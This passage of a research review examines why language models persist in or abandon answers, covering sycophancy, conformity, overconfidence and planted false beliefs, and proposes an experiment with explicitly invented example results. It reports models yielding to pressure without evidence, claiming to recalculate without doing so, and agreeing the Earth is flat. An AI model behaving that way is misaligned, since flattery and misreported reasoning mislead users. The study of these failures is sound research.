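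The labelling adds further doubt, because Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether a model had invented a detail without seeing the screenshot. It had to infer what the screenshot showed from the model's reasoning and actions, the cause of the failure and the correct solution, all given as text. A researcher checked the labels for 50 attempts against the reasoning and agreed with 92% of them. That is better evidence that the judge read the text correctly than that it was right about the screenshots. The analysis of the strongest models is more reliable, because the judge had the screenshots and a researcher independently labelled all 380 failures, matching the judge on 90.3%.

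Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to invent a detail. Between the shortest and longest quarters of each model's attempts, the share with an invented detail rose from 58% to 85%. If every passage of reasoning had a 10% chance of containing one, 8 passages would contain at least one 57% of the time, and 19 passages 86% of the time. Those figures are close to the 55% and 86% in the table, so a difference in length could explain the gap even if the models were no more likely to invent evidence after finding the right solution. A fair comparison would match the two groups by length.

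Longer reasoning doesn't usually entrench mistakes in other models either. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting from lowest to highest, the share of puzzles solved rose from 29.6% to 74.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 28.8% to 52.8% for GPT-6 Sol. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at around 30%.

The models' frequent guessing also makes it harder to tell why they kept wrong answers. In 81% of the 36 attempts, the model pressed "Verify" while unsure of its answer. In a paper-folding puzzle, Kimi K3 wrote that a wrong answer would probably reset the puzzle and allow another try. A model that submits an answer for this reason has kept it but may not believe it.

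A direct test would take a screenshot that the model had described with a false detail and show it to the model again without the earlier reasoning. If the model repeated the false detail, misperception would be enough to explain the mistake. If it read the screen correctly, something in the earlier text must have affected its reading. The image-swap test suggests that this sometimes happens, but either copying or commitment could be the cause.

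### Choosing where to look

A model can also keep a wrong belief because it never finds the evidence against it. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ESI-BENCH* with 3,081 tasks in simulated rooms. An agent starts with one view and a question, such as whether two teddy bears are touching. Before answering, it can take up to 30 steps to move, turn, and pick up or pour things. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 and 28 people, who had the same views and actions as the models.

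They compared four conditions: the first view alone, 30 views from a random path, views that the agent found by exploring, and views from a path known to reveal the answer (the ground-truth views). The table gives accuracy on five kinds of task. It leaves out the random views, which seldom helped much.

| Task | GPT-5, first view | GPT-5, exploring | GPT-5, ground-truth views | People, exploring | People, ground-truth views |
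|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting objects into containers | 45.0% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Whether objects touch | 40.0% | 64.2% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Objects behind transparent surfaces | 30.3% | 66.1% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| The shape that objects form | 25.3% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 74.3% | 86.3% |
| Matching objects to a mirror image | 39.8% | 52.3% | 56.8% | 89.8% | 92.0% |

On the first three tasks, GPT-5 did about as well as people when it was given the ground-truth views, so it could interpret the decisive evidence but often failed to find it. On the last two, it did poorly even with those views, although people could answer from them, so the main problem there was perception. For example, models could not tell whether three objects formed an equilateral triangle even from the ideal viewpoint.

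The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of choosing where to look. In tasks that involve moving objects, the ground-truth views also show the results of the right moves. An exploring model's prompt also contains a record of its earlier actions and brief summaries of what it saw, and an early misreading in that record could affect how the model reads later views. To test whether the mistakes come from the views or the record, an experimenter could give the same sequence of views to a fresh copy of the model without the record. If the copy did better, the record would be the cause.

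Hong and colleagues argue that models stick rigidly to their first impression, while people look for views that could prove them wrong. In one example, a model had to decide whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It guessed a cupboard, moved backward and to the left, and gave the wrong answer with more confidence than before, without trying a view that could have distinguished the two. If a cupboard and a piano would have looked much the same from those positions, the new views had a likelihood ratio near 1 and the model's confidence should barely have changed.

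In an appendix, Hong and colleagues counted how many explorations included clearly different viewpoints, how many included at least one contrasting view (one that distinguished between the possible answers or gave evidence against the first answer), and in how many the model changed its answer.

| Explorer | Different viewpoints | Contrasting view | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.8% | 62.7% | 41.3% |
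| Gemini 3.1 | 43.5% | 31.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5 | 39.2% | 28.7% | 16.4% |

People changed their answers more than twice as often as the models, but they also found contrasting views about twice as often. The last column covers all explorations, including those without a contrasting view. If every change followed a contrasting view, people changed their answer in 66% of the explorations that contained one, Gemini in 60% and GPT-5 in 57%. The real rates could differ, since some answers may have changed without one. Still, the models seem to have revised less mainly because they found less evidence against their answers.

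### Settling early and changing later

Models can settle on an answer early even when the picture never changes. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* tracked this in 18 models answering multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers cut off each model's reasoning after every step and measured the probability the model gave each option. Models often favoured their final answer before they began reasoning or within the first few steps. When that answer was wrong, its probability tended to stay high or rise as the reasoning continued, a pattern the paper calls "answer inertia".

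But the paper's own counts show many later changes. The table covers two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 mathematics problems with diagrams, each presented once with the full text and once with everything inside the image.

| Version and format | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text | 96 of 164 (59%) | 30 of 272 (11%) |
| Thinking, full text | 185 of 309 (60%) | 5 of 127 (4%) |
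| Instruct, image only | 146 of 283 (52%) | 47 of 153 (31%) |
| Thinking, image only | 162 of 328 (49%) | 16 of 108 (15%) |

Both versions corrected about half or more of their wrong first answers, and the Thinking version changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. It also relied more on its reasoning. With the full text, its accuracy rose from 29% before reasoning to 70% after, while the Instruct version's rose from 62% to 78%.

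With no limit on the number of steps, the Thinking version typically reached its final answer at step 6 when it was right and at step 1 when it was wrong. The Instruct version typically had its answer before the first step when it was right and at step 1 when it was wrong.

No new evidence arrived during the reasoning, so a model that had misread a diagram had little basis for correcting its answer. In one problem, two lines crossed and one angle was 50°, which makes the opposite angle 50° as well. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking both treated the two angles as adjacent and answered 130°. Before any reasoning, the Thinking model had answered 50°. It switched to 130° at the first step and kept that answer, so its reasoning did not rationalize its first answer. The probe experiments on text models also showed that a model can settle on an answer early and still change it later.

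### Too confident after one reply

A model can also become overconfident by giving too much weight to the first evidence it receives. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models that could not see the picture they were asked about and had to question a small, unreliable vision model instead. The vision model answered each question five times, and the language model received one of those answers and a count of how many of the five agreed with it. The researchers chose 1,000 problems that the vision model got right only one to five times out of 11 when asked directly. People could solve these problems under the same restrictions.

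To track the models' beliefs, Nguyen and colleagues replayed 2,000 conversations by two language models. At each step, they asked the model that had taken part how probable each option was. On questions about everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-7B gave one option a probability above 0.7 after the first reply in 46% of conversations. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 13%.

A rough calculation shows why 0.7 is too high. Suppose four options start with a probability of 0.25 each and the vision model names the right one five times out of 11, the best rate in the set. If its errors are spread evenly over the other three options, one reply should raise the probability of the named option to 5/11, or about 0.45. The language model did not have this error rate and often did not ask the original question first, but it could check how far the five replies agreed. A model that jumps from 0.25 to more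 than 0.7 has probably over-updated. It will then need stronger evidence to change its answer, even if it weighs all later evidence correctly.

By the end, Qwen2.5-7B's reported confidence averaged 0.93 when it was wrong and 0.89 when it was right. The instructions set a target of at least 90% confidence before answering, so these figures may reflect the prompt more than the evidence. Qwen2.5-7B's average probability for the correct option rose only from 0.25 to about 0.32. Qwen3.5-122B reached 0.44 on the photographs and 0.57 on questions about culture.

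After the first round, 23% of Qwen2.5-7B's questions asked for confirmation, such as "Is it true that...?", compared with 15% for Qwen3.5-122B and 13% for people. Such questions don't necessarily show bias, since the answer may be no, but they become uninformative if the vision model tends to agree with whatever the question suggests.

The task in one problem was to work out how a woman's boots and jeans were positioned. They were next to each other, but the vision model's replies to a human participant put the jeans over the boots, and then the boots over the jeans. The participant then switched to asking what was near each item and found the right answer. Both language models also received conflicting replies and detected the conflict, but they relied on how consistent the vision model's replies were, which was an unreliable guide to the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B first received the answer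 that the boots were on top, with two of five replies agreeing, and later that the jeans were on top, with all five agreeing. It answered that the jeans were on top. Qwen3.5-122B asked two more questions, followed the later replies because more of them agreed, and answered that the boots were on top. Nguyen and colleagues call this premature commitment, but Qwen2.5-7B had moved away from the first reply it received.

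## When is a changed answer a genuine revision?

A model that gives up a wrong answer has not necessarily revised a belief. Suppose a model correctly says "an eagle", the user replies "I think it's a parrot", and the model agrees. The user has offered an opinion but no evidence about the bird. If the same model gives up a wrong answer of "parrot" after a remark that also lacks evidence, the correction is no sign that it handles evidence well. The model may be deferring to the user, changing its answer whenever anyone questions it, or changing it by chance.

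### Would the answer have changed anyway?

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, two independent answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who asks a question, objects to the answer and asks again could mistake such a difference for an effect of the objection.

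In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how often models change their answers when nobody objects. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 short conversations with eleven commercial models. Each contained a question, an answer, pushback from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control left out only the pushback. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control.

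The direction of the changes also helps rule out chance. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on multiple-choice exam questions with four options. When four simulated peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers, and in 83.6% of those cases they switched to the peers' answer. If the changes were random and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models would have switched to the peers' answer in about 33% of cases.

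Models that change an answer to agree with several speakers may be responding to the text rather than to the speakers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating a single assertion changed answers at least as often as having several speakers make it. After abandoning a correct answer, the models gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.92, so high confidence in a changed answer doesn't show that the model had good reasons to change it.

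### Yielding without evidence

Huang and Zhang gave models short moral stories, such as one about pouring water on an open wound to clean it, and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without proposing another. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdict than in the control, in percentage points.

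| Model | User states a fairly confident opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, a model's rank under one kind of pushback barely predicted its rank under the other, so a model that looks firm in one test may yield easily in another. Models also yielded much more on questions where their answers varied between attempts. Claude Sonnet 5's yield rate was 91.7 percentage points above the control on its ten most uncertain stories, and 17.5 points above it on stories where it had given the same verdict all 21 times.

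Some models seem to change their answers when a user challenges them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model and a Llama model gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers under pushback, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. Indiscriminate switching could produce this gap even if the models had no particular tendency to favor wrong answers. On four-option questions, a model that switched to a random other option 42% of the time would lose 42% of its right answers and correct 14% of its wrong ones.

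Other models are more selective about which answers they change. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, challenged seven models with remarks such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". GPT-4o kept 76.7% of its right answers and 60.2% of its wrong ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 60.7% and 27.2%. On average, each of the seven models kept right answers more often than wrong ones. In three open models, the strength of the challenge made no consistent difference.

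In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for claims that models would never give up. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026 on five plain truths, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. The user appealed to friendship, argued that the model merely repeats its training data, exploited its earlier concessions and criticized how it argued, but never offered evidence about the claim itself. Every model eventually gave way, the older ones typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but yielded to the later arguments.

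The argument about training data applies equally to everything a model says, so it gives no reason to doubt the shape of the Earth in particular, and yielding to it is a failure. The study shows that such failures occur, but not how common they are. It counted a model as yielding if the model yielded in any of five runs, each up to 20 turns long. A model with an independent 1% chance of yielding at each of those 100 turns would be counted as yielding 63% of the time. Suspending judgment also counted as yielding, although it is a much smaller change than asserting that the Earth is flat.

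More capable models can also react against pressure. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), when all the other opinions on a moral question opposed theirs, these models adopted the opposing view 41.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for less capable models. They were most confident in their initial position when opinion was divided. If disagreement itself raised their confidence, that would be closer to defending their position than to weighing the other opinions.

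### Four criteria

A genuine revision should meet four criteria, and an experimenter can test each of them.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| The change depends on the quality of the evidence and not on pressure. | Give the model a sound argument or an unsound one of the same length and tone, and vary how insistent the user is. |
| It carries over to what the claim implies. | Ask about consequences that should change and about related facts that should not. |
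| It shows in bets and actions as well as in statements. | Offer a bet at a price between the model's old and new confidence. |
| It lasts. | Ask again later in other words, without adding evidence. |

The first criterion concerns why the answer changed, and the other three concern whether anything besides the answer changed. A change can meet the other three and still fail the first. If a flatterer talks a model into a false belief that it then applies consistently, bets on and keeps, the model has changed its belief, but for a bad reason.

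### Evidence or pressure?

Arithmetic tasks can show whether a model is correcting a mistake or just giving in, because the right answer is known. Huang and Zhang had models track a number through several rounds of calculation and judge whether it ended above a threshold. Under pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers far more often than its right ones. The user had supplied no evidence about the number, but the model usually got new evidence by redoing the calculation before changing its answer. It wrote out numerical work in 15% of control replies, but in 70% to 91% of replies to four of the six polite forms of pushback. At least 84% of those recalculations ended on the correct side of the threshold.

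When Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer, it mostly showed no work. When the user stated an opposite opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one reply, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value. Apologies and promises to check are therefore poor evidence of a revision. *Who Flips?* found about six times as many phrases such as "you are right" in replies that changed an answer as in replies that kept one, but such phrases may accompany the change without causing it.

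To test the effect of evidence quality more closely, Huang and Zhang put a complete calculation into Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply, either a correct one or one with an error in a single round. Under one form of dispute, the model corrected the faulty calculation 57% of the time and abandoned the sound one 6% of the time. Under another, the rates were 38% and 4%. The two calculations looked alike, so the model was responding to their content. However, the experiment used only 21 problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show the same tendency to keep sound calculations when the user stated an opposite opinion.

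Reducing a model's sycophancy does not necessarily make it more selective about when it changes its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for making models resist unsupported pressure often made them update less on genuine evidence too. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network. Suppose training reduces how often a model changes its answer from 75% to 30% when the user offers no evidence, and from 80% to 35% when the user offers good evidence. The model looks less sycophantic, but the difference between the two rates is still five points.

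*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that yielding and useful updating are correlated across models. Its test of useful updating included cases in which a wrong initial answer was followed by an assertion of the right one. A model that knows too little to tell a true assertion from a false one will adopt both at similar rates, which could account for part of the correlation. A test with arguments the model can check would be more informative.

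Real evidence can also make an answer worse. Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. For six of the seven models, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first. Those models responded to the evidence but did not use it well, much as Gemma did when it gave too much weight to opposing advice.

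### What else should change?

Suppose a user gives a model a blurred photograph of a bird on an ice floe. The model says that the bird is a gull and that it flew there. The user then uploads a sharp copy, and the model accepts that the bird is a penguin. Penguins cannot fly, so the model should also withdraw its claim that the bird flew there. It should still say that the bird hatched from an egg, since both gulls and penguins do.

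Probabilities make the requirement exact. Let the model's confidence be 0.9 in "gull" and 0.1 in "penguin", and suppose that a gull on an ice floe has a 0.95 chance of having flown there. The probability that the bird flew is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855

If the sharp photograph raises confidence in "penguin" to 0.95, the probability that the bird flew should fall to 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A model that answers "penguin" but still assigns "it flew there" a probability of 0.6 has changed little besides its label for the bird.

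The experimenter should ask each follow-up question in a separate copy of the conversation, because a question about flying may prompt the model to notice the conflict. For the same reason, "How did the bird get there?" is a better question than "Can penguins fly?" Another copy of the model should see only the sharp photograph. If that copy also says that the penguin flew, the fault lies in what the model knows about penguins, not in how it revises its answers. The question about eggs checks whether the model revises too much, as models did when they dropped well-supported answers after a user withdrew one reason.

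In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would apply false claims in tasks that depended on them without stating them. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and the tasks included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B each claim either in its instructions or through further training on thousands of invented documents. With both methods, the model applied most of the false claims. But when they told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, it largely stopped using the claims from its instructions but kept using most of those learned in training.

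Carry-over alone is therefore not enough to show genuine revision, because a model can work out the consequences of a claim it is only supposing. In the study by Sokol and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and then explained that ships fade into haze instead of sinking below the horizon. The explanation is consistent with a flat Earth, but a novelist could write the same passage without believing it.

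### Does the model bet on its new answer?

Stating a belief costs a model nothing, so researchers also look at what it does. Pal and colleagues asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 and asked it to bet against the forecasters' probability. Under one of the two goals they set, the best bet on "yes" is

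bet = $100 × (q − m) / (1 − m)

where q is the model's probability and m is the market's. If the model says 0.554 and the market says 0.454, it should bet $18.30 on "yes". If its probability is below the market's, it should bet on "no".

The models often bet against their own beliefs. No model's bets matched its stated or measured belief more than 79% of the time in any condition, and in many conditions the GPT models bet against theirs more than half the time. Under the goal above, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting at all. Poor betting skills do not explain this for the strongest models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin.

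The models saw the market's probability, which is itself evidence, only when they bet. Moving towards it should have made their bets smaller but not reversed them. A better explanation for the contradictions may be that the models could reason before betting, while one of the two measures of belief required an immediate one-letter answer. The high rates of contradiction may also be out of date, since bets and statements agreed much better in the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested.

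A test of revision should set the price of the bet between the model's old and new confidence. Suppose a model's confidence in "parrot" drops from 0.8 to 0.3 after it sees a sharp photograph. At a price of 0.55, it should have bet on "parrot" before and should bet against it now. A model that says "eagle" and still bets on "parrot" fails the test. The experimenter should first check that the model bets in line with its confidence when nothing has changed.

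In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probability that a fair die lands on a given face. They also measured the probability the models assigned to each number when completing a sentence such as "The die lands on face". They call the first a stated answer and the second a revealed belief. Models could give every face a probability of 1/6 when asked and still assign a much higher probability to 1 when completing the sentence. Mentioning unrelated events earlier in the text also shifted the probabilities.

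The models date from May 2024, and the term "revealed belief" overstates what the measure captures. A model that completes a sentence is predicting what a text would say, and a writer who needs an example roll may well choose 1 more often than a die lands on it. Still, the gap shows that evidence could change a model's answer to a question without changing its completions.

### Does the change last?

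A revised belief should persist after the topic changes and when the question is reworded. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested how long an update keeps its influence. It gave eight models a value, later replaced it with a new one, and then hid either the old mention or the new one to measure how much each affected the model's preference between the two values. Right after the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. A model could still answer with the new value at that point, but the old mention would still be affecting its preference, and rewording the question might bring the old value back.

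But asking again can change the answer by itself. *From Drift to Coherence* had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, keeping each answer in its context. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, even though it received no new evidence. The paper suggests that the accumulated answers come to summarize the model's own uncertainty, which steadies its later predictions.

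Settling on an answer did not make the model more accurate. On one set of common-sense questions, it was correct 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when the researchers took its answer from the whole sequence. Accuracy returned to 78% when they began the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently. A stable answer may therefore only be the point where the drift stopped, so any test that repeats a question needs a control in which the model answers equally often without new evidence.

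A genuine revision also has to last, but only until better evidence arrives. Slocum and colleagues tested durability by telling the model that it had learned something false. If the claim is false, the model may be right to abandon it after that warning. A fair test would give the same warning about true claims and check whether the model can tell them from false ones.

### A changed answer without a changed commitment

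Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from reasoning as if it were true. For example, a scientist can make predictions from a theory she thinks is false. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu applies this distinction to models that change their answers after a challenge. The model may have worked the problem out again, taken on a different role in the conversation, or changed an internal commitment, and each possibility calls for a different diagnosis.

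Wu's sharpest test uses the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's account of belief, on which an agent believes a claim only if the claim would stay probable, say above one half, given anything the agent might learn that is compatible with its beliefs as a whole. Suppose a model has confidence 0.9 that a bird is an eagle, and its beliefs don't rule out the user expressing doubt. If that doubt would lower its confidence to 0.4, the model never believed "eagle" in Leitgeb's sense. If the doubt would lower its confidence only to 0.85, a model that believes "eagle", follows Bayes' rule and reports its beliefs faithfully cannot then answer "parrot".

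So when a model does answer "parrot", at least one of those assumptions is false. It may have had no settled belief, updated badly, or said something it did not believe. As Wu points out, experiments that record only the two answers cannot show which.

Social psychologists draw a similar distinction between public compliance and private acceptance. Ni and Zou looked for this distinction inside models by asking questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that its capital is Madrid. Three scripted participants then claimed that the answer was Rome. When models switched to Rome, the researchers decoded their activations and looked for "Spain", which nobody had written. In three of four models, "Spain" ranked among the 100 most likely words clearly more often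 than an unrelated country did. When the researchers hid the model's earlier answer, this held in all four.

This suggests that the models had not replaced the premise behind their original answer. But the hidden-answer result shows that a model can work out "Spain" from the question alone, so finding "Spain" in the activations does not prove that the model still believed "Madrid". The activations also contained traces of the country behind the participants' answer. Strengthening the original premise restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, which suggests that the premise did not always determine the answer.

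Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found that models often gave a false answer in private without endorsing it in public, which is the opposite of compliance. Ten models discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with up to three of them arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately collected the other models' answers. When three models argued for the false answer, the others gave it in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one case, a model's private answer was already the false one when its public message politely expressed continued curiosity about the discrepancy.

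When a model is questioned privately, the discussion is still in its context, even though the audience is gone. These models gave the false answer only 0.2% of the time before the discussion began, so if they did come to believe it, that belief was specific to that conversation.

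## Which experiment would separate the explanations?

None of the experiments described so far separates all five explanations for why a model keeps its answer, but together they include most of the manipulations needed. Kumaran and colleagues showed a model its own answer, hid it, attributed it to another model or, on an easier task, replaced it with a wrong one. Other researchers varied the strength of the evidence, withdrew reasons, or asked models what the evidence meant. The proposed design below combines these manipulations, and its example results are invented.

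### The task and the sixteen conditions

The basic task needs evidence of known strength. A bag of coloured balls is equally likely to be one of two types. In type A, two-thirds of the balls are red and one-third are blue, and type B is the reverse. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each one back, and the model has to name the type. Each red ball doubles the odds in favour of A, and each blue ball halves them.

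After three red balls and one blue, the odds are 4 to 1 for A, so the model should answer "A" with confidence 0.8. The next nine draws, six blue and three red, favour B by 8 to 1, so confidence in A should fall to 0.33, as in the calculation about the pirate's bird.

When the new draws arrive, the initial answer is in one of four states:

- *Own answer shown*: the conversation contains the model's answer.
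- *Attributed*: the same answer appears in the same place, but the prompt says that another model gave it. The prompt states the same accuracy for both models, which Kumaran and colleagues did not do.
- *Hidden*: a placeholder replaces the answer.
- *Assigned*: a coin flip decides whether the model's reply says "A" or "B". These conversations start with two red balls and two blue, so that either answer is a reasonable guess. The other states need some problems with the same start for comparison.

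The experimenter crosses these states with four kinds of evidence: contrary, supporting, irrelevant (nine draws from a different bag) and none. The irrelevant draws show how much a model's response changes just because a new message has arrived. The condition with a hidden answer and no evidence shows how much answers vary by chance and whether asking twice has an effect. Asking twice had almost no effect on Gemma 3 12B, whose average confidence in that condition was within 0.001 of the ideal value.

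Armstrong (2026) used assigned answers in *Written Once, Read Differently*, writing "Yes" or "No" into the replies of 22 open models after a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asking a different question, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. Pushing activations in the direction that a "Yes" leaves behind moved the second answer towards "No" for 14% to 49% of questions in three instruction-tuned models, so the effect was more than repetition of a word. In one Qwen3 model, changing only the system prompt reversed how the model used the earlier answer, so the bag experiment should use several prompts. It also adds evidence between the two questions, which Armstrong's models did not receive.

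After the new draws, the experimenter copies the conversation. In one copy, the model names the type of bag, and in the other it only reports how many balls of each colour came out. The final answer cannot influence that report, although the initial answer still can.

The experimenter then takes back the first four draws, explaining that they came from another bag. If the model has seen no other draws, its confidence should return to 0.5. If it has seen supporting evidence, the remaining six red and three blue balls still favour A by 8 to 1, so it should keep its answer with confidence 0.89.

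### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes contrary evidence of 8 to 1. Its natural logarithm is 2.1, which is how far the log-odds should move.

| Explanation | Answer change | Confidence shift | Report of the evidence | Direction of misreadings | After a reason is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified persistence | Changes here, but not after weak evidence | About 2.1 in every state | Accurate | None | Confidence matches the remaining draws |
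| Unregistered evidence | Too rare in every state | Fits the misread draws, not the real ones | Inaccurate in every state | Unrelated to the initial answer | No change if the model misses the withdrawal |
| Under-updating | Too rare in every state | Too small in every state | Accurate | None | Confidence moves too little in every state |
| Copying | Rarer whenever the answer is visible, whoever gave it | About the same as when hidden, but from a higher start | Accurate | None | Keeps the answer while it is visible |
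| Rationalization | Rarer when the answer appears as the model's own | Smaller when the answer appears as the model's own | Often worse when the answer appears as the model's own | Towards the initial answer, whichever it is | Keeps the answer and gives a new reason |

To test for justified persistence, the experiment also needs weaker evidence, such as five blue balls and four red, which favour B by only 2 to 1. A model should keep "A" after those draws and drop it after the stronger ones.

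### A worked example in log-odds

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of confidence divided by one minus confidence. Confidence of 0.8 is a log-odds of 1.4, and 0.5 is 0. The effect of the evidence is

shift = log-odds with no evidence − log-odds with contrary evidence

with the initial answer in the same state both times. Suppose that three models produce these results:

| Model | Hidden: no evidence | Hidden: contrary | Shift | Own answer shown: no evidence | Own answer shown: contrary | Shift |
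|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Y | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Z | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

With the answer shown, as in an ordinary chat, all three end at 0.8, a confidence of 0.69 in "A", so they keep the wrong answer.

Model X weighs the evidence almost correctly, but only when it cannot see its answer, which points to commitment. Model Y moves by 0.6 whether or not it can see its answer, so the likely cause is under-updating. Model Z gives the evidence its full weight in both cases, but seeing its answer adds 1.3 to its log-odds before any evidence arrives. Gemma's results in the advice experiment looked more like model Z's than model X's.

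The next step is to check what happens when the prompt credits the model's answer to another model. If model X still moves by only 0.6, then seeing any answer reduces how far it moves. If it moves by 1.9, then an answer has this effect only when it appears to be model X's own. For model Z, the same comparison shows whether the extra 1.3 comes from the answer's text or from its apparent authorship.

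But the size of the shift does not always separate copying from rationalization. A model might copy its earlier answer in half of all runs and reason perfectly in the rest. It would then answer "A" in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of runs with no evidence, and in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 67% with contrary evidence. Its log-odds would fall from 2.2 to 0.7, a shift of 1.5 instead of the 2.1 expected from perfect reasoning, although it never misjudged the evidence. The attributed state helps tell the two apart here too, because plain copying should not depend on whose answer it is.

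In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's confidence was mostly above 0.9 when the prompt included both its own answer and supporting advice. This was too close to the maximum to test whether a visible answer makes supporting evidence count for more. Problems on which the model starts out evenly split between answers leave more room for confidence to rise.

### When the report of the evidence is wrong

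Suppose model Y reports five blue balls and four red when there were six blue and three red. A count of five to four favours B by only 2 to 1, which should move the log-odds by 0.7, so the model's shift of 0.6 is about right for the draws it registered. The diagnosis then changes from under-updating to failing to register evidence, and teaching the model to weigh evidence better would not help.

If model X counts correctly when its answer is hidden but reports five and four when its own answer is visible, the miscount appears only after commitment, as rationalization predicts. That miscount would account for nearly all of the fall from 1.9 to 0.6. Assigning answers provides a further test. If the model is rationalizing, it should count too many red balls when assigned "A" and too many blue ones when assigned "B". If it counts too many red balls either way, it is biased towards red rather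 than defending its answer.

If Model X reports the draws correctly in both states, it has taken in the evidence but given it less weight because of its answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) found a similar gap between recognizing evidence and acting on it. It tested nine models on rules about invented things, with names such as "Kitylu", so that remembered facts could not help. After each new fact, the models judged whether a conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. Several correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but did not revise the conclusion.

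Asking a model for a report can introduce new errors. On the easier problems in *DERELAB*, Gemma 4 12B was right about the conclusion 87.2% of the time, but about the effect of the new fact only 61.6% of the time. Counting balls is a simpler request, but the experimenter should still check first that the model can do it when the conversation contains no initial answer.

### Why assign the answer at random?

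Psychologists faced a closely related problem when they asked whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard test, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. For decades, researchers took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

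In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) argued that the pattern can appear even when no preference has changed. A ranking measures preferences imperfectly, and a later choice adds information about them. Someone who picks the item they had ranked lower probably liked it more than their ranking suggested, so they will tend to rank it higher the next time.

Their simplest example is a study in which four-year-olds chose between two things they had rated equally, and then between the rejected one and a third they had also rated the same. The children took the rejected one only 37% of the time, and the study's researchers concluded that rejecting it had made it less attractive.

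Chen and Risen explain the result with the example of a child who picks an apple over a banana, and so probably prefers apples. If a cherry is the third option, three orders of preference fit that choice: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The cherry beats the banana in two of the three. A child whose tastes never changed would therefore pick the banana over the cherry about a third of the time, so the result should not have been compared with 50%.

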